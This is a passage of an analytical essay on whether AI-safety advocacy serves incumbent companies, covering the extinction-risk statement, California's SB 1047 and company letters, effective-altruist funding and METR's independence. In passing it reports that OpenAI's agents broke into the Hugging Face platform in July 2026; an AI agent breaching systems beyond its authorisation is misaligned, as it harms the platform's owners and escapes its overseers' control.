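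Amodei objects to open weights on safety grounds, because the developer loses control of a model after releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that supporters value this loss of control, because it means no single company can decide who uses the models. A sincere regulator and a self-interested incumbent could therefore draft the same restriction. Telling them apart would require checking whether the restriction covers only models with dangerous capabilities or also cheap, harmless ones that take customers from the incumbent.

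By the end of 2023 the industry had split over the question, as one would expect if a real barrier to entry were at stake. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Star, described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying to shape the new rules in their favour, and who disagreed about what those rules should be.

The companies LeCun had named later behaved somewhat differently from what his accusation implied. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, OpenAI and Google signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public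 good, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Signing a letter commits a company to little, and companies can change their minds in three years, so this doesn't settle what OpenAI and Google wanted in 2023. But it makes it harder to claim that they have consistently tried to outlaw their open competitors.

### The replies

Hinton wrote in reply that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and that this did not fit the fact that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Business Insider also printed LeCun's response that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

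Hinton's reply is a strong answer to Ng, because someone who leaves a large technology company to warn people is unlikely to be doing that company's marketing. He was 75 and could afford to retire, though, so the sacrifice may have been modest. The reply does not answer LeCun, who already took Hinton to be sincere, and it is not evidence of whether executives at other companies believe what they say.

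Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, answered the charge most clearly through the policies he proposed. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which he published with Hinton, Russell and others in October 2023, called on the major companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future models and, if necessary, pause their development. Large developers would have found most of this expensive, though licensing could still have kept out newcomers, as LeCun feared.

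Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture (NBC Chicago, *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*). His denial is weak evidence either way, since he would have said the same if LeCun had been right.

### The statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's hearing. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the three executives LeCun later accused, signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

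More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out. Company executives attracted much of the attention, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society figures also signed, and that many of them did not share the executives' interests. Without the executives, the statement would still be a warning from some of the most cited scientists in the field. So the companies cannot have invented the fear, although they may have amplified it.

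The proportion of academics on the list doesn't show how many signatories were free of commercial ties, because academics can have them too. Hinton, for example, had worked for Google until that month. The list also doesn't show how widely the signatories' view was shared, because people who disagreed didn't sign. Nor does the statement refute LeCun's claim that most academics supported open AI research, since a scientist could favour open research and also fear extinction.

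The statement contained no proposal for a licence, a threshold or any other rule. It was therefore incomplete as a bid for regulatory capture, and people who wanted opposite policies could sign it. But Altman had already asked the Senate for licensing, and a public that feared extinction would be more likely to accept licensing.

### From motive to falsehood

Andreessen writes that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and that listeners should process their statements appropriately. Arithmetic shows how to do this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a disinterested scientist would have a 60% chance of warning of the risk if it were real, and a 20% chance if it were not. On hearing the scientist's warning, the listener should multiply the odds by 60/20, or 3, which gives odds of 3 to 9, a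 25% chance.

An executive who profits from a warning might be 90% likely to give it whether or not the risk is real. A listener who put the risk at 10% before hearing the warning should therefore still put it at 10%. A financial interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. The same reasoning applies when an investor in AI start-ups says that the danger is imaginary.

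A warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. That is possible. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives have typically played down the risks of their products. One could argue that a company that truly expected to kill its customers would keep quiet, and that a company that talks about it must be boasting. Andreessen comes close to this argument when he suggests that AI developers dramatise the danger to show how important their work is, and tells readers to watch their actions instead of their words.

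Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related point from the left in June 2023, when she told the Observer that the people warning about AI could pause it if they wanted to. This is probably the best argument for the claim about motive that doesn't depend on private documents. The usual answer is that a company may believe both that the technology is dangerous and that less careful rivals will build it anyway, so stopping alone would achieve nothing. That belief is very convenient for a company that wants to continue, but the company may still hold it sincerely. Its behaviour can distinguish sincere belief from self-interest only when it has a chance to slow everyone down, itself included.

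### The version from the left

Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that has long treated the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies as the central problem with AI. She and others on the left share Andreessen's suspicion of the companies but not his remedy. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now and lets the companies define the problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes this school as broadly in favour of regulation, in contrast to accelerationists such as Andreessen, who oppose it.

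According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial mainly complained that AI doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called the talk a diversion by some of the people who had invested in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted policymakers to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

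Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give a more recent version in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They argue that claiming a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power, and that debate over whether a future system might escape control pushes aside questions about energy, water, labour and the ownership of data. They add that such talk can shift responsibility. They complain that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the language of "rogue" AI made a corporate security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology.

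They add that licensing and computing-power thresholds may favour the leading companies, depending on how lawmakers design them. Andreessen worries about the same effect. But he expected extinction talk to produce more regulation, while the *Nature* editorial predicted less. Both could happen if companies used the fear to win a licensing regime and to avoid rules on privacy or copyright. A critic who predicts both, however, needs to say which rules the companies want and which they are trying to escape, or any outcome will seem to confirm the charge.

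The companies do not all gain from the same kind of talk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was giving away its models, so it had reason to prefer that emphasis. Gebru's motives were different from Clegg's, and her argument's usefulness to Meta is no reason to reject it.

### Does extinction talk distract people?

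Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into explicit premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

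Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and also made people worry. They note that politicians have acted on present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Rules on present harms could also reduce future ones, so attention to one need not reduce attention to the other. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does little good. Overall, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

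Their analysis is useful, but it relies on a few examples, and we can't tell from a law that passed which laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause. The least satisfying part is their argument that executives dominate policy debates because they already have power and resources. That is probably true, but powerful people can still use a frightening subject to keep a debate on topics that suit them.

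Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

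This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other things. But reading a few headlines is not much like living through years of coverage, and the participants could worry about any number of things, while parliamentary committees have limited hearing time and newspapers have limited space. The experiments did not test whether talk of extinction takes up that time and space, or whether it gives executives more influence over how lawmakers use hearing time.

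## California's SB 1047 and the companies that opposed it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to guard against mass-casualty disasters. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the bill asked developers to accept a rule. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, several of the leading developers gave officials their views on the bill in writing, which left less room for vagueness than calling for regulation at a hearing.

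### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training used both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. The bill also covered any model that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing figures, but the dollar figures would rise only with inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of an earlier version, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

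The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

Under the bill, a developer had to protect a covered model against theft before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and prevent them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to run the tests and take reasonable care to install safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance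 every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

The state Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

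SB 1047 required a developer to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after a model's first release, but no official had to approve the model in advance. Developers would therefore not have had to wait for permission, which is what would have made the licence Altman proposed in 2023 such an effective barrier to entry.

### The August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. When Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, the text required companies to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury and to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not build a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments removed that penalty and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. They also abolished a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division,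 and gave some of its powers to an existing agency and a nine-member board, whose members could not have a financial interest in the companies they regulated. The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

The perjury clause had caused a bitter argument. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener accused Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". In *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), he said the claim that developers would go to prison for releasing a model that caused harm was false and absurd. He was right, but Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim. It said executives could face criminal charges over what they had sworn to, which was a fair reading of the text at the time.

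The amendments did not satisfy most opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the legislature had substantially amended the bill, but still objected to its basic design. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter saying that the changes did not address most of the core concerns. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill and complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint seems inconsistent with the final text, in which much depended on whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

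### Whether start-ups and open models would have suffered

Wiener cited the $100 million threshold in response to worries about start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz called it largely meaningless, because many AI start-ups, including several the firm had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, so a company that raised $300 million and trained six models at $40 million each would never have crossed it.

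The firm also argued that technical progress would soon bring many start-ups under the law. It noted that the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, and it cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. But cheaper computing would have let start-ups out of the law. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million over a few years, a start-up could then train a model of that size and stay exempt. The firm also counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, but companies had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to further training of a model that the law already covered.

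Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about legal costs, because start-ups have to hire outside lawyers. The bill's spending threshold exempted small firms, but a challenger that spent $101 million on one model would have faced the same audits and paperwork as Google.

The objection about open-weight models was stronger. The bill would have made developers responsible for "derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a model and many altered ones. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these did not cause critical harm either, and their tests would have had to consider what other people might do to the model after release. This would have been hardest for open developers, who usually can't monitor their models after release. The final text eased one burden on them by limiting the shutdown duty to models they still controlled. But if an open model was dangerous enough,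 the only lawful option might have been not to publish it.

Meta had the most to lose from this. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that start-ups could have suffered indirectly, because many build on open-weight models they couldn't afford to train. It also quoted Wiener telling a sceptical audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source.

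Some people who did not work for AI investors also argued that the bill could favor large companies. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that it "might protect the Big Tech". Her institute receives money from Google and IBM, among others. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community. They wrote on 8 August, before the main amendments, but the amended bill kept the duty to consider model derivatives.

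### Where the companies stood

Two of the most important closed developers criticised the bill, even though it might have helped them by discouraging Meta from giving away competing models.

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "Oppose" on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported the aim of safe frontier AI, but that national security and competition with China required federal rules, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain. Kwon also listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would have backed a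 government AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have placed any duty on OpenAI.

Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to legislators and the governor's office in June. According to *Big Tech and the little guy*, she said the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had "expressed concerns", which is milder than OpenAI's formal opposition.

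In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support the bill as it stood but would do so if the legislature made a long list of changes. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, publicly supported the bill in late August (Fortune, 2024).

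| Who | Position | Reasons or terms | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules; feared that talent would leave California | Closed frontier models |
| Google | Critical | Would undercut innovation and do little about known risks | Closed frontier models and a cloud business |
| Meta | Critical | No standards yet exist to meet; unrealistic duties for open source | Open-weight models |
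| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Costs to start-ups and open models; vague terms | Holdings in nearly 100 AI developers |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Less enforcement before any harm; no new agency | Closed frontier models |
| Elon Musk | In favour | Gave his support in a public post | Owner of xAI |

This pattern counts against the effect claim, at least as a description of what the incumbents expected. The industry divided, as Carpenter and Moss would expect over a real barrier to entry, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill alongside Meta and the start-ups' investors. Salop and Scheffman's model suggests they had little to gain, because a law that binds only the largest developers raises their costs but lets most small competitors supply as much as before, so prices are unlikely to rise much. The bill could have reduced competition from open models,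 but OpenAI and Google either doubted that it would or thought the new liability would cost them more than they gained.

OpenAI wrote to oppose SB 1047 after the main amendments and only a week before the final votes. That was late to start bargaining for a weaker version of this bill, though that might still have been its aim.

Some of the bill's duties would have been unwelcome to incumbents for reasons unrelated to competition. It would have banned retaliation against employees who told the state about dangerous models, and The Markup (2024) reported that legislators had strengthened this part after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that he had given up his equity to avoid signing an agreement that would have barred him from talking about the company. Whistleblower protection does little to keep out new competitors,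 and the companies it burdens most are those with something to hide.

### The accusation against Dan Hendrycks

On 19 July Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, said that Dan Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The centre's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill and was one of its three co-sponsors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that launched on 16 July. Pirate Wires described Gray Swan's products as compliance tools that seemed well placed to provide the auditing data the bill would require.

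Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company and would not become one. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, put the value of his shares at about $20 million, though a newly launched company is hard to value.

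The criticism was reasonable when Pirate Wires made it. Hendrycks was backing a law that would have required developers to pay for audits, and he owned part of Gray Swan, a company in a closely related business. Even if Gray Swan never did an audit, developers that had to show reasonable care might have bought its security products. But the law would have applied to only a handful of developers, so the guaranteed market would have been small.

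He gave up the shares after the criticism, so we can't infer much from that about what he hoped for when his group helped draft the bill. But he could have kept the shares and withdrawn from the campaign instead, and someone who mainly wanted to make money from audits would probably have done that.

Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024) noted that Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI. That role linked the bill to Musk before Musk endorsed it. Hendrycks told Time that he held no xAI equity and took a salary of $1 a year. xAI was a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and it would have had to obey the same rules, so it is an odd example of an incumbent protecting its lead.

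### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic's July letter is the closest this case comes to a frontier developer drafting its own regulation. Anthropic proposed requiring companies that spend more than $100 million training a model to publish a safety protocol, but said the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, and the company might share liability even if someone else had misused its model.

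The legislature accepted the clause about the quality of the protocol, dropped the Frontier Model Division and the references to perjury, and removed a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models. It kept the customer checks that Anthropic had wanted to delete and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Anthropic thought the result was about halfway between the original bill and its own version.

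The letter is easy to read cynically. Anthropic already had a protocol of this kind and called itself a pioneer of such policies, so the duty it wanted the bill to keep would have required little change from it and forced slower companies to catch up. It also asked for narrower whistleblower protection and less supervision. The pricing section had little to do with catastrophe, as Anthropic said, but uniform prices would presumably have helped small buyers.

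Anthropic's other requests don't fit that reading. It asked for the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which kept smaller developers outside the law, and wanted the state to be able to raise the main threshold over time. A company trying to burden small rivals would want more of them covered. Anthropic was also willing to accept some liability for catastrophes that other people caused with its models, while much of the industry was fighting the bill's liability rules.

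Anthropic said in its August letter that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. One might expect a company that believed this to campaign for the bill, but Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign it. The letters are compatible with two explanations. Perhaps Anthropic thought a badly designed law would discredit later ones, a danger the August letter discusses. It may also have wanted credit for supporting safety without too much of the burden.

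### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings. He did not argue that the bill would protect incumbents. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

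Newsom worried that the bill would not reach small developers, which was almost the reverse of Andreessen Horowitz's fear that it would. A bill rewritten to meet his objection might have been harder on start-ups.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations", in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture requires more than showing that companies lobbied and then got what they wanted. Newsom did begin his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which could suggest that they influenced him. But several Democratic members of Congress from California had also urged a veto, and Newsom's stated reasons were not the ones OpenAI had emphasised.

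### A preference for weaker rules

The accusers' best answer is that incumbents prefer weaker rules they write themselves. A company that hopes for a mild federal law, or none, can oppose a strict state bill and still tell the public it favours regulation. The letters fit this fairly well. OpenAI wanted to leave the matter to Congress, which had passed very little technology legislation, and Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their own protocols contained.

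That is an accusation of corrosive capture, which differs from Andreessen's. His bootleggers wanted strict rules that would shut out start-ups, but in 2024 his own firm and OpenAI both tried to stop the same bill, which leaves his firm open to the accusation of corrosive capture too. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also doesn't show whether it wanted a mild law or none, because it would have opposed this bill in either case. Testing that required a milder bill, and Wiener introduced one, SB 53, the following year.

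## The charge against effective-altruist funders

The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had received more than $5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. People who make the network claim have found many links of this kind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attributes calls for an AI slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. In a September 2026 column for Townhall, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson wrote that "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". (Erickson added that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written the column with only a few edits from him.)

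### The two main funders

Effective altruism is a movement that took shape around 2010. Its members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many give to global health charities or campaign for farmed animals. Others think that preventing human extinction matters most, because extinction would also rule out every future generation, and they consider AI one of the most likely causes. The movement's reputation suffered when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent donor and later went to prison for fraud.

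The movement's biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A joint project between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell became an independent organisation, Open Philanthropy, in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, to causes that included global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

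Erickson says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy", but much of the AI money pays for research. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 in its *Funders*. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

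The other main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few other donors to make. An unofficial database, Longterm Wiki, lists more than 460 grants by the fund, many for less than $300,000.

### What happened to the Anthropic shares

In his column, Erickson wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of investment. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that Tallinn had led the $124 million round, and listed Moskovitz among the other participants, along with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Bankman-Fried led the next round a year later. Tallinn invested again, but Anthropic did not name Moskovitz as a participant. FTX had put $500 million into the company, and Fortune (2025) reported that the sale of its shares in 2024 brought in $884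 million to repay FTX's customers. Erickson's mistake barely weakens his argument, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund AI safety groups.

Moskovitz also sat on Anthropic's board as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to say which nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying the shares were "entirely in our foundation", and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying they had not literally gone to Coefficient.

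The value of the shares is uncertain. According to Protos, Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and a 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A viral post by the Substack author Kevin Bass about what he calls the "Anthropic Network" (Bass 2026) puts the value at more than $7.7 billion, which seems to treat the maximum as a known figure. Bass also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Protos found that the foundation's latest tax filing reported $10.1 billion in assets but did not mention Anthropic by name, so the claim can't be checked against the filing.

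Because Moskovitz gave the shares away, he can no longer profit from them, but the nonprofit that holds them still has a financial interest in Anthropic. If a licensing law raised Anthropic's value by 5%, a $7.7 billion holding would gain $385 million, which the nonprofit could use for grants. If a slowdown cut the company's value by a fifth, the holding would lose about $1.5 billion. Moskovitz nonetheless told the Times, as Anthropic was about to go public in November 2026, that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". A slowdown that bound every frontier developer might help Anthropic keep its position, so his statement doesn't settle whether the charge is true, but it is an unusual one for an investor to make in the week a company first sells its shares to the public.

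AI safety groups may come to depend on Anthropic's success much more than they do now. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each had about $3.7 billion (cited in Fortune, 2026), which would put their donations at about $21 billion. Anthropic's value has risen several times over since that estimate. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cautions that Silicon Valley founders have a mixed record as philanthropists, so the money may come late, go to other causes or never arrive.

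### Fellows in Congress and journalists in newsrooms

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in the American government. In 2022 it had set aside nearly $3 million for the people who became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Fellows worked for congressional committees and for the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Critics worried that the fellows would steer officials towards long-term risks and licensing, which might help OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

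Congressional offices have few people who understand AI and little money to hire them, so they have good reason to welcome a specialist whose salary someone else pays. A fellow who summarises a bill or drafts questions for a hearing can influence what a senator notices without lobbying for anything. Horizon said in its defence that it did not use the fellowships to promote particular policies. The offices also choose and supervise their fellows.

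A critic can easily document who paid a fellow and where the fellow worked. But to show that the fellow changed a clause to suit a donor, the critic would need drafts or colleagues willing to talk. Even then, the critic would have to rule out that the fellow simply believed in the change, as someone who applies for an AI policy fellowship might.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies had a more direct interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy, so anyone who objects to the Horizon fellowships should object at least as strongly to the ones the companies helped fund.

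Bass makes a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporting on AI and places fellows in newsrooms. Protos found two Coefficient grants to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient provided most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its journalism. Readers can check this claim more easily than a congressional fellow's work, because the articles are public.

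### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, became the accusers' main example in September 2026, when Dario Amodei suggested it as one of the outside evaluators that AI companies should let work in their offices. According to the Townhall column, Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Bass wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

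METR contradicts Bass, stating that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote on a forum for effective altruists that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports METR's August 2026 announcement that it had raised another $71 million in six months.

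Sacks was closer to the truth. METR lists among its supporters Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's Series A. METR therefore has financial ties to Anthropic's investors whether or not it receives anything from Moskovitz. It bans donations from AI companies' employees but not from their investors.

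Bass and others have concentrated instead on Moskovitz, whose link to METR is less direct. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove. If the grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14% of the total. Losing that much would have set METR back, but METR would have survived.

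The personal ties are probably more of a problem than the financial ones. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several prominent staff members came from Coefficient. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that ties like these would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, and this seems right.

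Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees and Anthropic can throw them out whenever it likes. But Gyges finds it strange to call this regulatory capture, because METR was never a regulator. The charge would fit better if a government gave METR's findings legal force, for example by requiring METR's approval before a company could release a model.

In December 2026 Hot Air, a conservative website, claimed that Anthropic, its investors and their associates "directly controlled" the institutions on which AI regulation would rely. In the same column, it conceded that the outside auditors were legally separate from Anthropic. Its better point was that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies and the AI safety movement knows how to do the auditing. A government that excluded everyone with ties to either would have to train its own evaluators, which would take years.

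Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding rules largely meet the financial condition. Operational independence is harder, because METR needs access to Anthropic's models and uses large amounts of free computing that Anthropic would otherwise sell. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

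Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market price, refuses payment that depends on the result, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Its income therefore comes from the companies it evaluates, while METR's comes from donors, some of whom have invested in one of those companies. METR could adopt Apollo's rule on financial interests and extend it to friendships and marriages.

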